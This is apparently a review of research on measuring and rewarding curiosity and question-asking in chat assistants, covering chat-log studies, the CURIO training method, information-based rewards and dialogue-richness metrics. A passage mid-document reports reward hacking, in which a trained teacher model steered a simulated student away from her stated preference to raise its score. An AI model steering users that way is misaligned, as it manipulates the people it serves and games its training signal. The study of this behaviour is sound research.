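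A program first extracted sentences that contained a question mark or wording such as "why" or "could you", and removed obvious mistakes such as questions inside code. Many questions in chat logs aren't addressed to the user, such as lines of dialogue in a story, so GPT-5-mini then classified whether the assistant was really asking the user each remaining question and, if so, what kind of question it was. Its input included the user's previous message and the assistant's whole reply. GPT-5-mini rejected about 16% of the candidates in OASST1 and 32% in WildChat.

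To check these labels, three people labelled 100 questions each, including 20 that all three saw. They agreed with GPT-5-mini 92% of the time on whether a question was curious. Two raters would sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa of 0.82 implies a p_e of about 0.56, since (0.92 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82. The three people agreed less often, on 80% of the 20 shared questions. That sample is too small to show much, and it may also have been harder than average, because Borah and colleagues chose it to include problematic and unclear cases.

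High agreement does not guarantee that the categories are well defined. The hardest distinction is between information-gap questions, usually the most common curious kind, and context requests, because both ask for something missing. The published prompt for GPT-5-mini describes the other five curious kinds but has no entry for information-gap questions. The nearest entry is "information request", and its example, "What topic should this be about?", is also the taxonomy's example of an ordinary context request. Presumably GPT-5-mini separated the two when it decided whether a question was curious. But a slightly different prompt could move many questions from one category to the other and change the headline percentages.

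One of the published examples also looks mislabelled. In OASST1, a user asks for a simpler answer about consciousness and redness, and the reply includes the question "How, then, did redness come to exist?" GPT-5-mini labelled this a curious causal question, but it reads more like a rhetorical question that the writer was about to answer. GPT-5-mini had instructions to treat such questions differently.

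### How common curious questions are

Borah and colleagues report that 17–28% of all questions were curious, and they call such questions rare. Their published counts give 16.8% to 26.2%. These percentages are shares of all the candidates, including those GPT-5-mini rejected. The last column below excludes the rejected candidates.

| Dataset | Candidates | Real questions | Curious questions | Share of candidates | Share of real questions |
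|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| OASST1 | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| LMSYS | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22.0% | 28.8% |

Between a fifth and two fifths of the real questions were curious. The share for the people who played assistants in OASST1 was in the middle of that range, so these figures are not evidence that models ask a smaller share of curious questions than people do.

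For individual models, Borah and colleagues calculated curious questions as a share of curious and ordinary questions combined. The share was 54% for GPT-4, 48% for Claude 2, 41% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 20% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4's share is hard to reconcile with describing curious questions as "rare". The models had different users and topics, so the shares are not a fair ranking. They also do not measure how often a model asks questions.

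The clearer result is that most of the models' curious questions were information-gap, causal or exploratory, and few asked users to reflect on their reasoning, take another perspective or imagine changed conditions. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* used a different taxonomy and found a similarly narrow range, with six families of models concentrating on fewer types of question than people did on Reddit.

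### What users wrote next

To find out whether users respond differently to curious questions, Borah and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary question from the same family of models and the same broad topic. Among the candidates, they picked the closest match on the length of the user's previous message, its number of questions and "epistemic markers" (words such as "why", "how" or "I wonder"), the length of the assistant's reply, the length of the conversation, and the question's place in it. They then compared what the two users wrote next.

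GPT-5-mini judged whether these next messages expressed curiosity in up to 2,000 pairs per dataset. Users expressed curiosity more often after a curious question, by 12.1 percentage points in WildChat, 9.5 in LMSYS and 13.7 in ShareGPT. In OASST1, which had only 468 pairs, the difference was 1.5 points and not significant. After further statistical adjustment, users' messages in the three datasets with real models were 3 to 11 words longer and contained more epistemic markers. But users were not consistently more likely to ask a question. The probability rose by 2.0 points in WildChat and fell by 3.5 in LMSYS.

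Longer messages are weak evidence of engagement here, because a user can answer "Would you like me to continue?" with a yes, while "Why do you think that happened?" needs at least a sentence. The comparison also covers only two kinds of question, so it cannot show whether users would have been more or less curious if the assistant had answered without asking a question.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the questions at random. Assistants may ask more curious questions when a user is already exploring a subject, and that user is likely to write something curious next, whatever the assistant asks. Matching reduced this problem but did not remove it. The usual check is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.1 as an imbalance. Before the assistant asked its question, users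 in the curious group had already used more epistemic markers, with standardised differences of 0.27 in WildChat, 0.48 in OASST1, 0.32 in LMSYS and 0.19 in ShareGPT. Their messages were also longer in all four datasets.

Regression can adjust for differences like these, and Borah and colleagues used it for the measures based on wording. But the judged-curiosity figures are unadjusted differences between matched pairs, so some of the 9.5 to 13.7 points may have been there from the start. Borah and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the assistant's question and its assigned type when it judged the user's message. They told it to judge only the message, and two people agreed with its labels 89.9% of the time. Still, including the type could have affected its labels in borderline cases, and they could easily have hidden it.

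They repeated part of the comparison with inverse-probability weighting, which uses all the eligible ordinary questions instead of one match for each curious question. A statistical model first estimates e, the probability that the assistant would ask a curious question in a given situation. Each ordinary question then gets the weight

w = e / (1 − e)

An ordinary question gets a weight of 3 if e was 0.75, and a weight of 0.25 if e was 0.2. The weighted group therefore resembles the situations in which assistants asked curious questions. The pooled results were similar. Users wrote longer messages with more epistemic markers but were slightly less likely to ask any question. The weighting corrects only for what the researchers measured, so a user's unrecorded interest in the subject could still explain the results.

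Borah and colleagues also divided users into thirds by how inquisitive their previous message was. In every dataset, epistemic markers increased most among the most inquisitive third, and the results for the others were smaller and mixed. Curious questions may mainly help people who are already exploring, or these users might have kept exploring without them.

### Following users for five messages

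The matched comparison found a clear increase in curiosity in the user's next message, but a separate analysis that followed users for five messages after the assistant's question seems to contradict it. In that analysis, users who had received a curious question expressed less curiosity than the control group in their first three messages. The groups were almost level in the fourth message (+0.1 points), and the curious-question group was slightly ahead in the fifth (+1.4 points).

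The two analyses used different judges, definitions and samples. In the matched comparison, GPT-5-mini applied a strict definition of user curiosity. In the five-message analysis, GPT-4o-mini applied a broader one to conversations that Borah and colleagues sampled separately, without the weighting described above. They sampled only complete sequences, which probably left out users who gave up after an unwelcome question.

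The five-message sample was also small, with 1,861 usable messages, or about 190 per group at each of the five points if evenly spread. With groups that size, the margin of error on a difference can be about ±10 percentage points, roughly as large as the effect in the matched comparison. All the 95% intervals included zero, so the contradiction could be due to chance or to any of the differences in method. Having GPT-5-mini apply the strict definition to the five-message sample would have ruled out some of these explanations.

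The evidence is too weak to treat the late rise as a sign that curiosity may emerge gradually, though Borah and colleagues call it an encouraging one. They describe two users who returned to the assistant's topic in their fifth message, one of them to ask whether schools themselves believe in meritocracy. Both had already expressed curiosity in their first three messages, so neither is a clear case of a delayed effect.

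### Preferring an answer and being made curious

For the survey, 50 people in the United States made 230 judgments. For each, they read a user's message and three possible replies: the model's original direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. A GPT-5-series model had written both questions. In one example, a user is thinking about changing careers but worries about regretting it. The direct answer suggests comparing finances, interests, skills and opportunities. The ordinary question asks whether the user would like a straightforward answer, and the curious one asks what would be hardest to give up and what a new career might make possible.

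People most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often chose the curious question as the reply that would make them "more curious or more likely to continue". Reflective and exploratory questions did best, and causal ones did worst. People were most open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research, and less open when the user wanted an explanation. In the chat logs, "why" and "how" requests were among the most likely to be followed by curious questions, so models may often produce these questions when people are less open to them.

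Loewenstein's account offers a simple reason why the responses users prefer can differ from those that make them curious. A good answer removes curiosity by closing the gap in the user's knowledge, while a question leaves the gap open. The survey's wording adds to the effect. Someone who asked for advice and received only a question is "more likely to continue" because they still need the advice, so some of the apparent curiosity may only reflect that need.

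The design may also have exaggerated the conflict. None of the three replies gave an answer and then asked a curious question, although an assistant can easily do both. The direct answer also always came first, which may have given it an advantage. The choice of messages may have had the opposite effect, because Borah and colleagues deliberately looked for messages where a curious question might have helped, though they added some where a direct answer seemed enough.

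Agreement between participants was low. For each message, the researchers calculated the share of participants who gave the most common response. When participants chose among the three replies, this share averaged between 73.5% and 77.4%. Random choices would have produced about 63–67%, because each message had only two or three judges on average. When participants answered "yes", "optional" or "no" to whether the assistant should ask the curious question, the average was 61.9%, roughly what random answers would produce.

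Borah and colleagues then defined "useful curiosity" by combining three of each participant's judgments:

u = 1 if C = 1, F = 1 and B = 0; otherwise u = 0

C is 1 if the curious question made the participant curious, F is 1 if they thought the assistant should or could ask a follow-up, and B is 1 if they found the question burdensome or unsafe. A question counted as useful if at least two people, and at least two thirds of those who judged it, gave it u = 1. It counted as not useful if it met the same thresholds for u = 0, and the rest were ambiguous. Although many of the messages had seemed promising, only 18 questions were useful, fewer than one in five, while 39 were not useful and 36 were ambiguous.

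The rule leaves out preference, so a question can count as useful even if everyone would have preferred the direct answer. Borah and colleagues defend separating preference from benefit by citing research in which learners favoured methods that felt more effective but taught them less. That is a fair point, but it means other evidence has to show the benefit. The survey did not measure whether anyone learned more or made a better decision, so the rule has no criterion validity yet.

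They also tried to predict which of the 57 clear cases were useful. One measure was the probability that a classifier would rank a useful question above one that was not, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only the type of request scored 0.66, and one given only the kind of curious question scored 0.61. With just 18 useful examples, the difference could easily be noise, but these results don't suggest that the taxonomy is the best guide to which questions are useful.

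### Whether asking shows curiosity

The extraction program skips an assistant's request for information if it has no question mark and none of the listed question words, so "Tell me more about your argument" isn't counted. GPT-5-mini's definition of user curiosity, however, included users' imperative requests for explanations. The count also doesn't measure how the assistant uses the reply, so an assistant that asks a perceptive question and then ignores the answer gets the same credit as one that builds on it.

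Changing an assistant's instructions can raise the score sharply. In a pilot on 80 messages from the survey material, GPT-5-mini included a curious question in 1.2% of its replies when told to answer directly, 52.5% when told to ask questions when needed, and 83.8% when encouraged to ask curious questions. These differences are much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model in the chat logs, although the denominators differ. A ranking of assistants by this score could therefore depend more on their hidden instructions than on the underlying models.

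Wang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in a curiosity questionnaire designed for people. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it was a curious student, or a human with no emotions, substantially changed its scores. Some models also answered inconsistently. On a scale about enjoying new knowledge, the internal consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers was 0.29, compared with 0.86 for people. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have no stable, intrinsic trait of curiosity, but they report the persona experiment for only one small model. Consistency also varied a lot between models, and GPT-4o's was 0.91 on the same scale.

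Borah and colleagues avoid this dispute by using "model curiosity" to describe only observable behaviour, not an inner state. This is a good reply to the objection that a model following instructions isn't really curious, because the model still asks the questions. But it doesn't make the number of questions a good target. The pilot did not test whether the extra questions helped anyone, and Borah and colleagues write that asking more questions would not necessarily be more useful. They also warn developers against using the work simply to prolong conversations. A stricter measure would check whether the assistant learned anything from the user's reply, and researchers have tried rewarding that kind of learning in training.

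## Rewarding a model for learning about its user

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) score an assistant on what it learns from the user's replies rather than on how many questions it asks. Their method, CURIO, measures curiosity by how much the assistant's turns reduce uncertainty about what kind of user it is talking to. They also train assistants on this score, so their results show what can happen to a conversational measure once it becomes a training target.

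### How the reward works

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model that imitates human preferences scores what the assistant writes, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In multi-turn RLHF, the assistant is scored only when the conversation ends. If a fitness adviser recommends the wrong exercise after ten turns, one low score does not show that the mistake was failing to ask about a bad knee in turn two. Wan and colleagues also point out that some groups of users dominate the training data, so a model can get fairly high rewards by treating everyone like the majority.

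CURIO adds a reward at every turn. Besides the assistant and the reward model, training involves a user simulator, which writes the user's replies, and a "user model", which estimates the probability of each possible type of user from the conversation so far. After each reply, the user model updates its probabilities, and the assistant receives a reward that depends on the update.

Suppose a student learns best from either stories or hands-on activities, and the user model gives stories a probability of 0.4. She in fact prefers stories. The assistant asks what she remembers from last year's history lessons, and she describes a tale about a shipwreck. If a student who prefers stories is six times as likely to give that reply, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six:

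(0.4 / 0.6) × 6 = 4, so the new probability of stories is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The probability of the true type has risen by 0.4, and in the simplest version this increase is the assistant's reward. In CURIO, a language model produces these probabilities and may not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

Now suppose the assistant had asked "Wouldn't it be more fun to build a model ship?" and she had politely agreed. If that reply is six times as likely from a hands-on learner as from someone who learns best through stories, the odds that she learns best through stories fall to 1/9, a probability of 0.1. The user model is now more certain than it was at the start, but it is wrong.

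### Six versions of the reward

Wan and colleagues compare several ways to score an update. In the table, b and b′ are the probabilities before and after the user's reply, u* is the user's true type and n is the number of types. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(b) = −Σ b(u) ln b(u)

Entropy is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when the user model gives one type a probability of 1. The last two columns show the result of each formula for the two conversations with the student, without the discount that reinforcement learning usually applies to later rewards.

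| Reward | Formula | After the open question | After the leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b′(u*) − 1/n | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Change in accuracy | b′(u*) − b(u*) | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Change in log accuracy | ln b′(u*) − ln b(u*) | 0.69 | −1.39 |
| Certainty | ln n − H(b′) | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Entropy reduction | H(b) − H(b′) | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Information gain | Σ b′(u) ln(b′(u)/b(u)) | 0.33 | 0.23 |

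The first three rewards depend on the student's true type, which the researchers know because they assigned it to the simulator. The other three depend only on the user model's probabilities, so they are positive even when the user model has moved toward the wrong answer. Certainty and entropy reduction are about twice as high after the leading question as after the open one.

The rewards also differ in how they add up over a conversation. Changes in accuracy cancel out when the user model reverses itself. If the probability of stories goes from 0.4 to 0.8, back to 0.4 and up to 0.8 again, the total is still 0.40. Information gain is never negative, so its total over the same sequence is about 1.05. Under the accuracy reward, an assistant that has reached 0.8 earns another 0.30 for each further turn, even if it learns nothing more.

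Change in accuracy, change in log accuracy and entropy reduction are examples of potential-based reward shaping, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. The extra reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives a value to each state of the conversation and γ is the discount. Adding such a reward does not change which policy is best. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that it makes the best policy easier to learn. For a conversation that ends, the guarantee requires Φ to be zero at the end. Otherwise the extra rewards sum, without discounting, to the last value minus the first, and the assistant gains by finishing in a state with a high Φ. The guarantee also concerns the best possible policy, and a model in training may settle on a worse one.

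### A fitness adviser and a teacher

In the first test, an assistant plays a health adviser who talks to a simulated user and then recommends one of eight exercise strategies. Each user's profile, built from 20 attributes, determines the correct strategy. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations), the adviser was right 54% of the time. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO reached 87.5%.

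The ordinary method did noticeably worse with new users than with those used in training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, whereas CURIO had learned to ask questions that distinguish between users. The improvement of 19 points is large, although 87.5% is the best result among several versions and may be slightly inflated by chance.

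This test suits the method unusually well because identifying the type of user is almost the whole task. A form with 20 boxes could in principle collect everything the adviser needs. The result therefore shows that the reward teaches a model to elicit relevant facts, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model converses.

In the second test, a model teaches a topic to a simulated student with a preferred learning style, so personalisation is only part of the task. Gemini compared pairs of conversations and judged which teacher had adapted better to the student's true preference and which conversation was better overall. All the accuracy-based rewards significantly improved personalisation over ordinary multi-turn RLHF.

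The results for conversation quality were mixed. Gemini rated the version that rewards the change in log accuracy above the baseline and every other version, which supports the abstract's claim that CURIO personalises conversations "all while maintaining conversation quality". But Wan and colleagues also write that the potential-based rewards as a group had a "relatively smaller negative impact" on quality, so some versions made the conversations worse.

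### Steering users toward an easier type

With the entropy-based rewards, the teacher did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. One student said she preferred stories, but the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They believe the teacher had learned to make the user model confident that every student belonged to the same type, which reduces entropy as effectively as identifying the student's actual type.

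This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Entropy reduction may reasonably describe a conversation between people who aren't trying to maximize it. But once a model is trained on it, the score no longer distinguishes learning a student's preferences from dictating them.

The baseline had a similar fault. Its reward model did not account for the individual student, so the teacher drifted toward a "role-playing video" style that scored well but matched neither preference. This makes the baseline rather easy to beat on personalisation.

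Wan and colleagues addressed the steering with the accuracy-based rewards, which fall when the user model moves away from the user's true type. This works because simulated users come labeled with their true type. With real users, a developer would have to get the labels another way, perhaps by asking people afterwards, or go back to the rewards that encouraged steering.

### Users who fit no type

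The user model's probabilities must add up to one over the listed types, even for a student who fits none of them, such as one who likes stories in history and experiments in chemistry. The model may become confident that she is one type only because the last lesson was about history. An "other" category would help, but it would not give the assistant any information about how to teach her.

CURIO also assumes that a user's type stays fixed throughout the conversation. But a good teacher might help a student who prefers stories come to enjoy experiments. The accuracy-based rewards would penalise this as a mistake, even though changing her preference is different from pretending that she had always liked experiments. Even a perfect match to her preference may not help her learn, since learners can favour methods that teach them less.

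The score depends on the user as well as the assistant. If the user explains her preferences fully in her first message, the assistant has almost nothing left to learn and earns almost no reward. If she answers evasively, the assistant can ask excellent questions and still earn little. A fair comparison between assistants would therefore need the same users, or very similar ones. The students in DSTC12, by contrast, rated how much a bot *tried* to get to know them.

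Some newer methods do without user types. Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, measure an assistant's uncertainty about which films to recommend. They ask the assistant for five lists of five films and calculate the entropy of the titles, giving more weight to films near the top of each list. Without this weighting, entropy is about 2.3 bits if all five lists contain the same films and 4.6 bits if no film appears twice. The reward is the amount by which entropy falls after the assistant's turn and the user's reply.

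They trained Llama-3.2-1B on this reward, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the user. The trained assistant found the right film in up to 32.8% of 1,036 test conversations, compared with 25.4% before training. Training on a reward that combined correct recommendations with an LLM judge's rating of interactivity gave 30.0%. On a smaller set of 99 conversations, the best new version scored only 1.3 points higher than the model trained on the combined reward, a difference of about one conversation.

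The reward favours anything that gets an informative response, not only questions. Bai and colleagues note that recommending a film and asking for the user's opinion can also work well. But their reward is ungrounded in the same way as CURIO's entropy reduction, and an assistant could earn it by persuading every user to choose the same popular film. The improved hit rates suggest this did not happen on a large scale. In 300 conversations written by people, entropy fell by only 0.04 bits per turn on average, so either the speakers learned little about each other's tastes or the measure misses much of what they learned.

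### Whether the assistant uses what it learns

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a turn if the user's reply changes what the assistant does next, so even a perceptive question gets almost no reward if the assistant ignores the answer. The method calculates the probability of the assistant's next action twice, once with the reply in the history and once with a placeholder saying that no information was found. The reward is the average difference in log probability over the words of that action. If a user wants a flight next week and adds that she is leaving from Leeds on Tuesday, a search for Tuesday flights from Leeds becomes much more likely, so the reward is high.

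Training with the information reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across a range of tasks from 0.267 to only 0.312. When Kong and colleagues combined it with a reward for completing the task, the score rose to 0.455. The combined method gives the information reward more weight when several attempts at a task have similar outcomes, and less when some clearly succeed and others fail.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the assistant was earning rewards by asking vague questions that draw out long answers. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted clarifications and 12.4% were generic open questions. Generic questions became much more frequent when the researchers removed the adjustable weighting, so the same information reward can lead to different kinds of questions depending on what else the training rewards.

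In *InfoPO*, the model in training also supplies the probabilities that determine its reward. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that the reward can then drift as the model changes. They use a frozen copy of the model to measure how much the user's reply raises the probability of the known correct answer. Freezing the copy keeps the standard constant but does not remove any faults it already has. The teacher in CURIO learned to exploit a user model even though that model was separate from it.

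*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also combines the two kinds of reward. It scores expected information gain for the next question only, but counts success over three questions, so a question can be rewarded for making a later one more useful.

### Burden, privacy and interest in the subject

None of CURIO's six formulas includes the effort a question requires from the user. Two questions that raise the same probability by the same amount get the same reward, even if one takes a second to answer and the other requires the user to find her medical records. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each extra turn and caps the reward for a single question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) considers the effort of reading a question and whether it was avoidable because the user had already answered it or the assistant could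 have looked it up.

Li and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward when the assistant asks about a request that was already clear. Their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions about financial tables and 26.0% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, the question was already clear in around three fifths of the conversations where the model asked for clarification.

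Models can also ask too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training greatly improved models' performance when they had to ask a fixed number of questions. When they could choose how many to ask, one trained model got about two fewer answers on average from patient simulated users, and another got about five fewer.

Privacy is harder to protect with a small penalty, because sensitive facts are often the informative ones. A fitness adviser might learn more from asking about medication than from any other question, and CURIO would reward that question accordingly. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can also infer sensitive facts without asking. An assistant that avoided every sensitive question could still build a detailed profile from passing remarks.

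CURIO rewards interest in a subject only when it reveals something about the user. If a student mentions black holes, the assistant is rewarded for finding out whether she likes stories, but not for wondering with her what happens to information that falls in. CURIO's definition of curiosity is much closer to getting to know a customer than to epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge.

An assistant that learns about its users may also change how they treat its answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions. The questions made people more satisfied and more likely to feel understood. But people also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement they had stated. They accepted such errors more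 often when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. The assistant had still respected the preferences it learned by asking, so those conversations would have counted as successes under a reward for learning about the user.

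## Measuring the richness of a dialogue

People might call a dialogue rich because its wording is varied, because it gives the user new and relevant information, or because it contains a lot of evidence about what the user thinks. A dialogue often has one of these properties without the others. For example, if an assistant explains twenty useful facts in varied wording to a user who only types "ok", the transcript will contain almost no evidence of whether she found them helpful. Longer replies also complicate the measurement because they tend to lower the usual score for varied wording and raise the scores for content.

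### Varied wording

The best-known measure of varied wording in dialogue research is distinct-n:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences

Suppose a visitor asks how to get to a museum, and the assistant replies "Take the 12 to the station, then the 40 to the museum." The reply has 12 words, 8 of them distinct, so distinct-1 is 8/12 = 0.67. It has 11 two-word sequences, and only "to the" occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 10/11 = 0.91. Another assistant answers the same question with "Purple violin Tuesday soup under seven quiet ladders beyond Norway maybe button." No word occurs twice, so it scores the maximum of 1.0 on both measures.

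The visitor then asks the first assistant how to get from the museum to her hotel, and it replies "Take the 40 to the station, then the 12 to the hotel." For its two replies together, distinct-1 falls to 9/24 = 0.38 and distinct-2 to 11/22 = 0.50, although the second reply is as useful as the first. The assistant could raise its scores by calling the station "the terminal" in the second reply, but the visitor might then look for a different building.

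Longer texts reuse common words, so the score usually falls with length even when the content stays diverse, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out. Psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech had met this problem long before. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose a correction:

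EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different words if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. Across ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with people's ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. With only ten systems, these improvements could be due to chance.

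The correction does almost nothing for a single dialogue, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the corrected score length-independent. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used to demonstrate the problem, the expected number of different words in a text of 1,000 is about 984, so the correction changes the score by less than 2%. It matters only for much larger samples, such as all of a system's replies pooled together. A safer approach is to compare texts of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) does this by grouping 800,000 model-written stories by word count and then ranking each new text against stories of its own length.

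*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used distinct-n on conversations about ethical problems in which a simulated user became steadily more heated. GPT-4o also rated five chatbots from 1 to 10 for respectful tone, for ethical guidance, for empathy, and for specificity and engagement. The last column averages all four ratings.

| Chatbot | Reply length (tokens) | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Specificity and engagement | Average rating |
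|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmo-3B | 43 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Emotional-Llama-8B | 112 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 170 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Cosmo-3B wrote the shortest replies and had the second most varied wording, but its ratings were by far the worst. Deng and colleagues argue, on weak evidence, that Llama-2 and Emotional-Llama got inflated engagement ratings because their long, repetitive replies looked detailed. Emotional-Llama, a further-trained version of Llama-3, wrote replies about 60% longer than Llama-3's but got a lower engagement rating. Some of the apparent repetitiveness is also due to the length of the replies. Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a chatbot's replies in one conversation share, is better evidence that Emotional-Llama was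 repetitive. Emotional-Llama scored 0.31, compared with 0.17 for Llama-2, even though Llama-2's replies were longer.

Newer models have made lexical diversity even less useful as a test. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 112 everyday writing tasks to 18 models, including Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model had higher lexical diversity than human writing in all four domains, so SlopBench dropped it as a sign of quality. The human texts were older emails, blog posts, tweets and workplace messages rather than answers to the same tasks, which may explain part of the gap. SlopBench instead checks how often a model starts with the same five words when it repeats a task up to ten times. Someone who uses an assistant every day would notice that kind of repetition, but distinct-n computed on a single conversation cannot detect it.

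### New and relevant content

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) proposes a measure of how much new, relevant information an assistant's answers add. The information gain here is about the subject of the question, whereas CURIO's was about what type of user the assistant was talking to.

The method splits each answer into sentences and uses an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector z, a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Each sentence also gets a weight w, which is higher the more closely it resembles the user's question and zero if it is unrelated. A matrix J keeps track of the directions that the dialogue has already covered, and each sentence updates it:

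J_new = J_old + (w/σ²) z zᵀ

Here σ² is a fixed noise level. The information gain from a turn is

gain = ½ ln(det J_after / det J_before)

where det is the determinant, which grows as the dialogue covers more directions. The dialogue's score is the sum of the gains.

With the default settings, a sentence with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1 scores ½ ln 3 = 0.55 at the start of a dialogue. An exact repeat scores ½ ln(5/3) = 0.26, and a third copy scores 0.17. An equally relevant sentence whose vector points in an entirely new direction scores the full 0.55.

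He and colleagues predicted that people would prefer whichever of two dialogues had the higher score. Leaving out ties, their predictions matched human preferences for 84.0% of pairs in MT-Bench and 65.8% in Chatbot Arena, two collections of conversations with language models. They also matched 71.6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, but those labels came from an AI model. Six LLM judges, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with people on 72–82% of the MT-Bench pairs and 60–66% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. The judges were at a disadvantage because they rated each dialogue separately on a scale of 1 to 10, and He and colleagues counted equal ratings as errors.

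The score can never fall when an assistant adds a sentence, so it might simply reward length. To test this, He and colleagues padded answers with text about twice as long as the original. Irrelevant text raised the score by 0.5%, repeated sentences by 2.5%, and new relevant material by 105%. The formula implies a much larger increase for exact copies, so the program may remove duplicates before scoring.

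These tests show that irrelevant text does not raise the score, but assistants are more likely to pad their answers with relevant material that the user does not need. If the reply about the museum also covered ticket prices, opening hours and the history of the bus network, its score would probably rise with each addition, even if the visitor was hurrying to catch the bus. He and colleagues also did not test how well length alone predicts people's preferences.

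Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, did make that comparison, using televised debates and community meetings. People rated how far each contribution advanced the discussion. The best automatic predictor, which counted relevant changes to a running list of each speaker's claims, correlated with the ratings at 0.726, compared with 0.697 for length alone. Human ratings of novelty and relevance improved predictions well beyond word count, so content matters, but the count of claim changes captured little that length did not.

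The information-gain measure can also miss factual errors, because it depends on the direction of a sentence's vector, not on whether the sentence is true. When He and colleagues replaced a correct fact with a false one, such as the wrong capital city, the true version scored higher only about 66% of the time with the default settings. Other settings raised this to 93%. They leave factual accuracy to other measures.

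A measure that ignores accuracy can reward an assistant for making a mistake and then correcting it. When the assistant wrongly assumed that a traveller meant the US state of Georgia and then corrected itself, both adapter recommendations would have counted as progress, so it would probably have outscored an assistant that gave the right answer immediately. A check such as "So you mean the country?" would earn little if it mostly repeated what the user had said. The measure in *CIG* also scores restatements low, though Chen, Lau and Frermann acknowledge that they can help a discussion.

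### Evidence about the user

Before scoring a conversation, researchers should ask whether it contains enough evidence for the score, argue van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025), in *Measure only what is measurable*. They start from media richness theory, which holds that means of communication differ in the cues they carry. A phone call carries tone of voice, for example, and a text message does not. They extend the idea to differences between chatbots, mainly those used in customer service, and propose these dimensions:

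| Kind | Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| What the system allows | Form of interaction | Buttons, writing, speech, signing |
| | Modalities | Text, audio, image, video |
| | Physical presence | Picture, moving avatar, embodied agent |
| How people use it | Length of interaction | Under 5 turns, 5–10, more than 10 |
| | Length of responses | One or two words, short phrases, full sentences, extended responses |
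| | Genre | Information request, transaction, instruction, discussion |
| | Duration of use | Once, repeatedly over a short period, extended use |
| | Scope | Narrow, broad or open domain |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues want evaluation measures to have "conversation requirements", just as software has system requirements. A few written replies may be enough to judge fluency, and the full conversation can show whether the user completed the task. Satisfaction or attitude to a brand may need much more evidence. If a conversation does not meet the requirements, researchers should use another method, such as a questionnaire.

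The paper is a proposal, not an experiment, and it sets no minimum requirements for any measure. Its research agenda is to develop a standard way to quantify richness, find which features of conversations relate to which constructs, and then set those requirements. It also suggests designing chatbots to draw out users' views. For instance, an apology or a "have a good day" might prompt a reply that reveals the customer's mood.

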